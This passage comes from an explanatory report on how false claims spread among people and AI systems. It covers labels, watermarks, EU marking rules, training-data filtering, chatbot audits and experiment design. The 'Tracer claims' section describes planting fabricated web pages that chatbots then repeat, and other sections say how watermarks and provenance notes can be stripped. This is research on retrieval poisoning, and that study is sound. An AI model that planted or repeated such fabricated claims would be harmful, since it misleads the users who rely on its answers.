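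Withholding the correct answers could do more harm than the false answers would have done. If people responded as they did in Costello's experiment, where correct information discouraged more posts than false information encouraged, the delay would prevent about 13 posts and allow about 84 that correct answers would have stopped. This calculation assumes that people had already heard the claim, were undecided about it and would be unaffected by a refusal, but a reply saying that the story is still unconfirmed might discourage posting too. Falling refusal rates show that developers have instead moved toward answering.

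A second proposal is to have the model recheck its evidence before answering, much as an accuracy prompt does for people. Researchers have tested only simple versions, namely the general warnings that Yu and Becker and their colleagues gave to groups of AI agents. Those results suggest that rechecking would help most when the model can find or recall something that contradicts the claim. In a data void, the model may find the same false page again.

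Even a modest improvement could matter if people and AI systems keep passing a claim back and forth. In the earlier two-type example, reducing the number of new human spreaders per AI spreader by 20% was enough to make the claim die out. Developers could also add friction to intake. There is some theoretical support for this in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where slow updating is beneficial.

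Jahn and colleagues note that Twitter has capped automated tweeting, but they give no estimate of the cap's effect on false claims. A cap would probably have done little about the supersharers of 2020, most of whom seem to have posted by hand. It could matter more for AI agents that run on a schedule. An agent that posts every 30 minutes produces 48 posts a day, and a cap of five a day would cut that by about 90%. But an operator with ten such agents could still publish 50 posts a day, so the platform would have to cap each operator's total. Platforms often can't tell which accounts share an operator.

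## Source labels and source filtering

Most friction slows true and false claims alike. Source labels, which show where a claim comes from or how reliable its source is, could be more selective. The main kinds of label differ in what someone must know to apply them.

| Label | What the labeller has to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability rating of an outlet | The outlet's record | False claims in good outlets |
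| Warning that a claim is false or disputed | The facts about that claim | Claims that nobody has checked |
| "Made with AI" | How someone produced the content | False claims that people wrote |

A source can have a reliability rating before a claim appears, which avoids the delay that weakens fact-checks. A label marking content as AI-generated gives no information about whether the content is true.

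### Ratings of news outlets

*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. The shield is green if NewsGuard considers the outlet reliable and red if it does not. In May and June 2020, the researchers offered a random half of an American survey panel an incentive to install the extension. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the web visits of 968 of them.

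After about three weeks, the labels had not measurably changed how much news people read from unreliable sites. Belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement did not change either, and the survey was large enough to rule out even small effects.

Most participants had little to gain from the labels. More than 65% had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment. The news participants read had an average reliability score of 87.6 out of 100, far above NewsGuard's pass mark of 60, so they would have seen mostly green shields.

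The labels may have helped the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets. Their average score rose by 5.4% while the extension worked and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version ended, perhaps because they had learned which sites to avoid. One would expect an effect in this group, but the evidence is weak. The group had only about 97 people, split between two conditions, and Aslett and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. They tested each tenth of the sample on five measures in two periods, and 100 comparisons would produce about five significant results by chance.

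The experiment also measured reading and belief, not sharing. If supersharers are 0.3% of users, a sample of 968 would contain about three of them, too few to show whether ratings affect the people who post most of the links.

### Warnings on some posts but not others

Warnings about specific claims work better than source labels. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans and found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. The warnings had a smaller effect on people who distrusted fact-checkers, but still reduced their sharing by 17%. By the formula used for friction, a 25% cut in sharing would stop a claim if its R were below 1.33 and every copy carried the warning.

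Most false posts carry no warning, and readers may take that as a sign that they are true. Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* describes research which found that labelling some articles as false made people give more credibility to unlabelled ones, which the researchers called the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, led by Gordon Pennycook and published in 2020, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When half of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without one.

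On these figures, if a platform labels a fraction p of false headlines, people will share 16% × p + 36% × (1 − p) of them overall. Labelling therefore reduces sharing below 30% only if p is above about 0.3. A platform that labelled a tenth of its false headlines would increase their sharing from 30% to 34%.

That result is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that readers draw the same conclusion from a missing label no matter how rare labels are. Someone who sees one warning a week has little reason to assume that every other post has been checked. The problem also shrank when the researchers marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. With both kinds of mark in use, people were willing to share about 27% of the unmarked false headlines, slightly fewer than with no labels.

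### "Made with AI"

AI labels tend to lower trust in true and false content alike. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested them in 2024 on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This held for both true and false headlines, whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Participants assumed that an AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision, which is often wrong.

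The label may matter less when the content includes an argument. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policy questions. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten believed the label. This may be because readers can judge the reasons in an argument, whereas a bare headline gives them little to go on besides its source. Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, so what they write is closer to an argument than to a headline.

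Fake videos can also keep influencing people after a warning. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes (AI-made videos) in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession after a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

If an AI label reduces sharing of everything it marks by the same proportion, it acts like general friction and can reduce the spread of true claims more than false ones. It could also create a version of the implied truth effect, in which readers assume that unlabelled content was made by people and is therefore more trustworthy.

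### Watermarks and signed metadata

A platform can apply AI labels reliably only if it can tell what an AI made. Developers help by attaching provenance marks, which record the origin of a file or text in a form software can read.

Files such as images are usually marked with a signed note in their metadata, in a format called C2PA. The developer's software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the developer signed the note and that nobody has altered the file since. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but anyone can remove the note. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or saving it again can also strip the note.

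Copied text loses its metadata, so the mark has to be in the words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" may be almost equally suitable, and a model would normally pick between them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the random number used for the pick. Each choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can count how many choices match it.

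Suppose a text contains 20 choices between two equally likely words. A watermarked text matches the key on all 20, while an unmarked text would do so by chance about once in a million times. If somebody rewords half of the choices, about 15 will still match, and an unmarked text reaches 15 about once in 50 times. In a text with 100 choices, the same rewording leaves about 75 matches, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Real edits remove more matches, because changing a word also changes the random numbers for the words that follow it.

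Short texts are hard to watermark, which seriously limits the use of watermarks against false claims on social media. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of the EU's marking code agreed to treat texts under 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, as too short to watermark without affecting quality. Most social media posts are shorter than that. Factual sentences are also harder to watermark than descriptive ones because the model has fewer words to choose from, and code is harder still.

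Even a clear watermark match shows only that a particular company's model probably processed the text, whether by writing it, translating it or heavily editing someone else's work. A missing watermark shows even less, because the text could come from a person, another company's model or a model whose operator has switched the watermark off. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch it off.

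In early December 2026, ordinary readers could not check text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offered text detection only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, media and researchers, and to some business customers. Its tool for checking files was open to everyone.

Watermarks could also help developers filter training data. A developer holds the key to its own watermark, so it could find and remove its older models' output from newly collected data. This would slow the spread of errors from one generation of a model to the next, but the developer could not detect a competitor's watermark without the competitor's key or detection service.

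### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

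The duty to show people a label is much narrower. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), it applies to people who use AI professionally, and covers deepfakes and AI text published without human review or editorial control to inform the public on matters of public interest. An article like those Iranian operators polished with ChatGPT would need no label if an editor at the outlet had reviewed it and the publisher took responsibility for it.

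Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Grok's developer, xAI, was not among them but must meet the same legal duty by other means. Content already available before 2 August needs no mark, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

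Providers also lack a common marking technique. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported on 2 December that officials were still drafting technical standards for marking and detection. Until companies' marks are compatible, a platform that wants to label AI text may have to query each company's detector separately.

### Dropping sources from training data

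A developer can also remove a source before training instead of labelling it. The Latvian company Tilde blocked known propaganda sites from the training data for its TildeOpen model. According to the paper *TildeOpen LLM*, the remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The team sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by which words tended to occur together, then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

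The second step removes text about certain topics, whether or not the text is true. A Russian article that debunks a false claim about the war uses many of the same words as the claim, so the filter would tend to delete both. More of the model's information about the war would then come from other languages, and the model might be more likely to repeat a false claim from a Russian page it later retrieved. Whether this happened is unknown. The team's five benchmarks for the base model covered grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam knowledge, but did not test resistance to propaganda.

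Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much a blocklist misses. They collected search results in nine languages for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, and trained annotators judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported the narrative. Of the 388 that did, a list of known propaganda domains caught only 35%. Most of the pages it missed were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. An LLM that read each page did better. Their rates imply roughly these results for the whole collection:

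| Filter | Supporting pages removed | Other pages removed | Supporting share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Domain blocklist | 137 | About 180 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 reading each page | About 270 | About 100 | 7% |

The blocklist removed more harmless pages than harmful ones. But a page can support a narrative without stating a falsehood. For example, the list missed a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe, which is partly a matter of opinion. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other. Respectable outlets seldom publish plain fabrications, so a blocklist may work better against those than these figures suggest.

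Reading every page is practical when a chatbot retrieves ten of them for an answer. Reading the billions of pages in a training set takes far more computation, so filtering by a list of domains remains the quick first step.

### Ranking and showing retrieved sources

A search system can multiply each page's relevance to the question by a reliability score for its site. A false page with a relevance of 0.9 on a site rated 0.2 then scores 0.18 and ranks below a page with a relevance of 0.5 on a site rated 0.8, which scores 0.40. In a data void, where no more reliable page exists, the false page still comes first, however low its score. The system therefore also needs to discard pages below a minimum score, even if the model then has to answer that it found no reliable source.

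A filter that requires a minimum score must either reject or accept sites that nobody has rated. Rejecting them excludes new local newspapers and specialist blogs, while accepting them lets a propagandist get around the filter by registering a new domain. Site ratings also can't stop a false page on a trusted site, and the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted did relatively well on established sites.

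If the model instead shows the source and lets readers judge it, a link alone gives most of them little help. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 chatbot answers that cited a site in the Pravda network without endorsing the false claim, and only one of them warned that the site was a source of disinformation. Most of these answers came from Copilot, so the rate may not hold for other chatbots. A reader who sees a Pravda site cited next to ordinary news sites could reasonably take it for one of them. The researchers suggest that search engines detect queries that fall into data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot along with the results.

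### Whether models weigh a source's reliability

LLMs can rate the reliability of news sources with some accuracy. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine LLMs to rate news sites and found an average correlation of about 0.5 with human experts' ratings. The models' ratings correlated much more closely with one another, at about 0.8, so combining ratings from several models would not remove their shared errors. Larger models often gave no rating for obscure sites because they had too little information. This is sensible, but it leaves ratings missing in data voids, where they would be most useful.

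A model that knows a site's reputation may not use that knowledge. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models pages with conflicting answers to disputed questions. The models mostly favoured pages that closely matched the question, and a propagandist can easily write such a page. They largely ignored features that people find important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

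Models respond to a source when it is explicit. Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory statements attributed to different sources. The models favoured statements attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media, much as the simulated agents in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment trusted meteorologists over rumour-spreaders. But repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse that preference. A network of 150 sites that republish the same stories provides such repetition, so a system should merge copies before passing them to the model.

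Models can also be biased in how they respond to sources. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* found that models agreed less with the same statement when the researchers attributed it to a person from China. A reliability score based on an outlet's record is easier to defend than the associations a model learned in training.

### Who rates the raters

Critics object that source ratings give whoever compiles them power over what other people read. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of taking part in a "censorship cartel". The objection is stronger for filtering than for labels. A reader who disagrees with a red shield can still click on the link, but chatbot users can't see which sites the developer left out of the training data, and the excluded outlets may never find out.

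One reply to charges of bias is to publish the criteria, so that an outlet can dispute a specific score. NewsGuard scores outlets on stated standards, such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners, and it has given red shields (failing ratings) to both the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit. A developer that filters its data could also publish its list of sources. Choosing and weighting the criteria still takes judgement, but different raters seem to reach similar results. Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in 2023 and found that they mostly correlated highly. This makes it less likely that an outlet's rating depends on one company's quirks, though all the raters could still share a bias.

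Another reply is to ask the public. In a 2019 study, Pennycook and Rand had almost 2,000 Americans rate their trust in 60 news sites. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This was partly because people distrusted sites they had never heard of, and the ratings became much less useful when the researchers counted only people who knew the site. Distrust of unfamiliar sites would correctly lower the rating of pravda-en.com, which has 955 visitors a month, but it would also lower the rating of an honest new newspaper.

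## Measuring spread and testing interventions in a mixed population

Researchers have mostly tested fact-checks, friction and source labels on people or on AI systems, not on both together. To find out how a measure works in a population made of both, they would need these counts for each claim:

| Route | Exposure | Adoption | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to people | People who saw a post making the claim | People who newly believe it, from surveys | People who then post it |
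| People to AI systems | Systems that retrieved or trained on text making the claim | Share of relevant answers that present it as true | Answers and posts that carry it to others |
| AI systems to people | People who received an answer making the claim | People who newly believe it | People who post it and otherwise would not have |
| AI systems to AI systems | Agents that read another system's text making the claim | Agents that then assert it | Messages and pages they publish |

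Multiplying such counts gives the cross terms in the two-type matrix. For example, if a chatbot that has picked up a claim repeats it to 20 people, and 2% of them post it because of the answer, each AI spreader creates an average of 0.4 new human spreaders.

### Designing an audit

An audit can measure how often AI systems assert a claim, but the result depends on which claims it tests. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) took 100 claims on five topics from fact-checkers' articles, mixing well-documented claims with newer ones. The study reworded the claims so that a chatbot's search would be less likely to return the original articles. Such a sample contains only claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, so its error rate is probably lower than the rate for claims nobody has checked.

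The questions need fixed wording, because rewording them could also change the answers. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, wrote 573 questions, each in 22 versions, and put them to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions were about unfolding events, while others had answers that should have stayed the same. The team also asked 32 control questions on subjects such as arithmetic and medicine. If the answers to those change too, the developer has probably altered the whole system.

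Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the models' answers, and some of the shifts could not be explained by any announced update. Such a shift could be mistaken for the effect of a fact-check, which is another reason to ask the models on the same days about similar claims that have not been fact-checked.

Auditors also have to ask each question more than once, because answers vary. Alyukov and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question. The two answers differed in whether they supported the false claim in 17% of pairs for Gemini and 3–4% for the other three chatbots. Gemini supported the claims in 13.5% of its answers overall, so two independent answers would differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.135 × 0.865). The observed 17% implies a correlation of about 0.27 between answers to the same question.

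With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ, n answers contain as much information as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Gemini gave 104 answers, eight per question, which provide about as much information about the overall error rate as 36 independent answers. A team that can collect 400 answers will therefore learn much more about that rate by asking 400 questions once each than by asking 50 questions eight times each, which would be equivalent to about 138 independent answers. The team would still need to repeat questions to follow one claim over time.

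An audit can question a chatbot through its website or its API, and the two may give different answers. Alyukov and colleagues typed their questions into the websites. Cen and colleagues used APIs because the websites limited the number of questions and could adapt answers to past chats. Their study cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. A sensible compromise is to run the full audit through the API and repeat a random sample of the questions on the websites.

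Someone then has to code the answers by published rules, so that others can see what counted as repeating a claim. LLMs can do much of this work. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one model picked out the factual claims in each message and another searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. In an earlier test of this procedure, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with separate judgments of accuracy. Scores can correlate well with other judgments and still be consistently too lenient, so a team should also code a random sample by hand. The coding date also matters, because a model that searches the web months later may find corrections that did not exist when the chatbot answered.

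### Following a claim through its rewordings

People and AI systems rarely repeat a claim word for word, so searching for one sentence misses most copies. Researchers can follow a claim by matching paraphrases:

1. They write the claim as one sentence and decide which variations still count as the same claim.
2. Software turns every post, page and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The tool that Cen and colleagues used produces 384 numbers per text.
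3. The software calculates the cosine distance between each text and the claim, which is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|) for embeddings u and v. A distance of 0 means that the two point in the same direction.
4. A person or an LLM reads the texts below a chosen distance and marks whether each one asserts the claim, denies it or asks about it.
5. The team records the time, language and source of each match, and checks a random sample of more distant texts to estimate how many copies it missed.

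The reading step is essential because "Zelensky banned Truth Social" and "Zelensky did not ban Truth Social" have similar embeddings. Cen and colleagues' tool also works only in English, so following the Pravda network's claims would require a multilingual tool.

The order in which copies of a claim appear doesn't show who copied whom. In a laboratory, researchers can find out by changing one detail. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) gives AI writers two histories of earlier articles that differ only in a detail such as the launch vehicle of a NASA spacecraft, then compares the articles they write next. If the altered detail appears more often after the altered history, the history caused the increase. On the web, researchers can't rerun events with one detail changed, but they can publish a detail that exists nowhere else.

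### Tracer claims

An invented claim with a unique detail can serve as a tracer for how claims spread, as bixonimania did by accident. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested a more harmless claim. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes how he persuaded chatbots that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, he spent 20 minutes writing a page about a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the false claim, but Claude was not.

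A systematic version needs several topics and days. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented ten low-risk subjects and published one post about each on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. Each post contained markers, details that an answer could have taken only from the planted text. The researchers then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each subject every day for a week and collected 2,100 answers.

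For an invented snack shop, 51% of answers cited a planted post and 48% contained a marker. For a smart door latch, the figures were 22% and 17%. The planted posts had no success with one subject, apparently because the platforms misread or rewrote its name. Recording citations and markers separately is useful because a system can cite a page without using it, and vice versa.

Tracers mostly measure what happens in a data void, so they would overestimate how easily a false claim about a well-covered subject gets into an answer. They are also of little use for studying people, who have no reason to look up a door latch that doesn't exist.

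Publishing tracers means putting false statements where strangers can find them. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classifies Germain's test as an AI incident in which harm had already occurred. That classification seems severe for a joke about hot dogs, but it would be hard to dispute for an invented disease. At a minimum, researchers should avoid tracers about health, money, elections and safety, and name real people only with their consent, as Germain did. Even a fake snack shop could cause someone to make a wasted trip. An ethics committee should approve the plan before publication, and the researchers should replace the pages with an explanation on a fixed date. They can't recall copies that other sites have made or that a developer has already used in training.

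Researchers can also use true claims as tracers. For *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017), researchers had experts write new Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and published a random half. Ideas from the published articles appeared more often in later scientific papers than ideas from the articles held back. The same method would work with chatbots if researchers published a random half of a set of obscure but accurate facts and held back the rest for comparison. Using true facts avoids most of the ethical problem, although they may spread differently from false ones.

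### What people really ask

Researchers can use chat logs to measure how often people ask about a claim, which audits and tracers cannot show, and to see whether the user or the chatbot named the claim first. WildChat, the collection that Qiu and colleagues analysed, came from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Researchers can also ask volunteers to download and donate their chat histories.

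Volunteers who donate their chat logs may differ from other users, and they can leave out conversations that embarrass them. The logs also contain private details about people who never agreed to take part. Software on the donor's computer can reduce this privacy problem by selecting relevant conversations and letting the donor review them before sending anything.

Rarity is harder to overcome. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns a particular claim, WildChat's 838,000 conversations contain about 84 of them. At one in a million, there would probably be one or none. Measuring reposts is harder still. Suppose 10,000 volunteers donate both their chats and their social media posts for 30 days, and the rates match the earlier invented example for a chatbot with 100 million users:

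| Step | Number in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Questions, at five per person per day | 1,500,000 |
| Questions about the claim, at 1 in 10,000 | 150 |
| False answers, at 10% | 15 |
| People who repeat the claim because of the answer, at 2% | 0.3 |

A panel of that size could not measure the effect for a single claim, so researchers would have to pool hundreds of claims or get the counts from AI companies. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that these companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would supply the denominators without exposing anyone's conversations.

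### Why ordinary A/B tests fail

Platforms usually test a change with an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the new version and the other half keep the old one. The comparison is fair only if one group's treatment does not affect the other group, and this condition fails when a claim spreads from person to person.

Suppose a claim has R = 0.8, and a prompt makes people 20% less likely to repost it. If half of users see the prompt, both halves encounter the claim equally often, because their feeds mix posts from everyone. Treated users repost 20% less than the others, so the A/B test shows a 20% reduction. But if everyone saw the prompt, R would fall to 0.64 and the average chain would shrink by 44%, from 5 posts to 2.8. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "global treatment effect" for the difference between treating everyone and treating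 no one, which is the quantity a platform wants to measure.

The two groups can also affect each other through a shared model. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that the versions under comparison usually learn from pooled data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a large experiment that randomised whole countries to test an algorithm promoting recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher in those that had shared more content with the treated countries before the test. The old algorithm had apparently learned from people's behaviour in the treated countries.

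With chatbots, this kind of interference can hide an effect completely. If a platform shows a new fact-check to half of its users, a chatbot with web search can find it and use it in answers to both groups. The share of false answers might then fall from 30% to 10% in both, and the A/B test would show no difference.

Several designs reduce the problem, each at a cost:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness here |
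|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Randomise groups that interact mostly among themselves, such as countries | Few clusters, and one chatbot may serve them all |
| Separate data | Give each group of users its own search index or model | People still talk across groups, and each model has less to learn from |
| Staggered roll-out | Randomise the date on which each region gets the measure | Regions that start early can affect those still waiting |
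| Switching periods | Treat everyone, then no one, in random order | People and models keep what they learned |
| Randomising by claim | Treat some claims and leave others alone | Closely related claims can affect each other |

In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, separating the data reduced symbiosis bias but could introduce a new error, because less data may reduce one algorithm's performance more than the other's. Separation is fairly practical for a chatbot with web search, since software could hide a page from half of the users. Training two versions of a large model for one experiment would be far more expensive.

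The design should remove only the influence between groups. Brennan and colleagues note that an algorithm's feedback on itself should count as part of the measured effect. For example, if fact-checks reduce false posts and a chatbot then repeats fewer of them, the change in the chatbot's output is part of the fact-checks' effect.

### A trial of fact-checks

Randomising by claim suits fact-checks because a published article reaches people and chatbots at the same time. Fact-checkers also receive more claims than they can handle, so some already have to wait, and a trial could choose which ones by lottery.

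Each week, the participating organisations would list false claims they have enough evidence to debunk. If a claim could cause immediate harm, they would publish an article on it at once and exclude it from the trial. They would pair the remaining claims by language, topic and number of posts so far. A coin toss would decide which claim in each pair gets an article within a day and which waits 14 days.

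The outcome for people is the number of new posts that assert the claim from day 1 to day 14. The team would find these posts by paraphrase matching, and the coders would not know which claims had an article. The outcome for AI systems is the share of answers that present the claim as true. The team would ask six chatbots four fixed questions about each claim, twice each, on days 0, 3, 7 and 14. It would also count posts that quote a chatbot and answers that cite the fact-check, to see how often people and AI systems pass the claim or its correction to each other.

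The trial needs roughly this many claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 16 × σ²/d²

Here d is the effect and σ is the standard deviation between claims. Numbers of posts vary widely, so the calculation uses their natural logarithm. A 30% fall in posts lowers the logarithm by about 0.36. The standard deviations below are guesses that a pilot study would have to replace.

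| Outcome | Standard deviation | Effect to detect | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts (logarithm) | 1.0 | 30% fewer | About 125 |
| Posts (logarithm) | 1.5 | 30% fewer | About 280 |
| Posts (logarithm) | 1.0 | 10% fewer | About 1,400 |
| Share of false answers | 30 points | 10 points lower | About 140 |
| Share of false answers | 30 points | 5 points lower | About 560 |

About 300 claims in total would therefore be enough to detect fairly large effects on both sides, and would require 57,600 chatbot answers. A group of organisations could do this in a year or so. Detecting smaller effects would take many more claims. In the study by Slaughter and colleagues, Community Notes reduced reposts over a post's whole life by 11.6%, and detecting a fall of that size would take about 1,000 claims per group.

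Other outlets would also debunk some of the waiting claims. If they debunked 30% of them and their articles worked equally well, the measured effect would shrink to 70% of its true size, and the trial would need twice as many claims. The result also would not cover the most dangerous claims, which the trial excludes and for which fact-checks may matter most.

A third group of claims could show how much of the effect on people comes through chatbots. The articles correcting these claims would be open to readers but closed to AI companies' crawlers. If people posted a claim less often when chatbots could also read the article, the chatbots probably passed on the correction. But this part of the effect may be small, and detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many claims. Some chatbots would also find the blocked corrections on other sites that quote them.

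### LLMs as stand-ins for people

Because trials with people are slow and expensive, researchers often simulate the people with LLMs. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested this against three surveys: 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Various LLMs were given each respondent's demographic details, attitudes, habits and personal network (the people they talk to). The models estimated how accurate the respondent would find each false claim and how willing they would be to share it.

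The simulated answers had a moderate correlation with the real ones, but the relationships between answers were badly distorted:

| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, real people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| The same, simulated people | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains, real people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| The same, simulated people | 83% | 76% | 74% |

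In the simulations, people shared almost exactly what they believed. Real people's sharing often differs from their beliefs. Costello and colleagues, for example, found that conversations with a chatbot changed belief much more than willingness to post. A simulated fact-check that lowers belief would therefore lower sharing by nearly as much, which could greatly overestimate its effect on real sharing.

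The models' answers also depended on attitudes, such as trust in science, and very little on personal networks. When Choi and colleagues removed the network information, they could predict the simulated answers almost as well as before, but their predictions of the real answers were clearly worse. This is a serious flaw in a simulation of spread, which depends on contact between people. They also found that text linking misinformation to attitudes is common in one open collection of training data, which may explain the bias but does not prove that the text caused it.

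Simulated people are also too predictable to use for planning a trial. In the health survey, the profile left 93% of the variation in real people's beliefs unexplained, compared with 17% for simulated people. If a researcher used the simulated figure to plan a trial that adjusts for the profile, the planned sample would be about five and a half times too small.

The study tested individual survey answers, not whole simulated networks, and it turned picture memes into text for the models. Newer models may do better, but many published simulations used older or smaller ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini appear many times in the list compiled by Jiang and colleagues. For now, models can reasonably stand in for people when researchers are looking for faults in a questionnaire or comparing possible designs, but estimates of how much a measure reduces spread should come from human participants.

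Small experiments can combine real people with a real AI system. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated statements before and after an exchange in which some heard from an LLM bot. Their ratings moved towards the correct answer by 0.35 points on average with the bot and 0.10 without it. Such experiments can measure how people respond to AI systems, and a researcher could add a step in which the system learns from what participants write.

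### How much of the web AI writes

The share of web text that comes from AI affects how often AI systems take in one another's output. Estimates of this share differ partly because some cover only new pages and others all pages.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) sampled English websites from the Internet Archive and estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published ones by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all English pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) put the share for pages in all languages at 24% in August 2026, rising by about 8 percentage points a year, and the share for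 English pages at 33%.

The last two studies used the same web archive, Common Crawl, and the same detector, Open Pangram, yet their figures for all English pages differ by a factor of three. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for errors, which in the simplest case works like this:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

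The Pew team's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed, a fair estimate of its false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram catches about 72% of fully AI-written English text. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, so the correction alone does not explain the gap. The teams probably also used different cut-offs for AI editing. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, which suggests a looser cut-off than Pew's. A stricter cut-off misses more AI text, so Pew's corrected figure could be well above 13%.

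Detection is much less reliable outside English. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI writing on benchmark texts in other languages, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. If AI was involved in writing 20% of such mixed-language pages today and the detector catches 72% of those, about three in five flagged pages were written by people. Detectors can therefore support an estimate across millions of pages, but they are poor evidence about any single page. They also work badly on very short texts, so they are unsuitable for most social media posts.

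Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of AI text in a month's new websites and the rate of factual errors, although about three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed believed there was one. They had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a modest link. The share of pages containing AI text also differs from the share of AI text in what people read. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but on 11.6% of pages from the most connected sites, which probably have more readers.

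### Access to data

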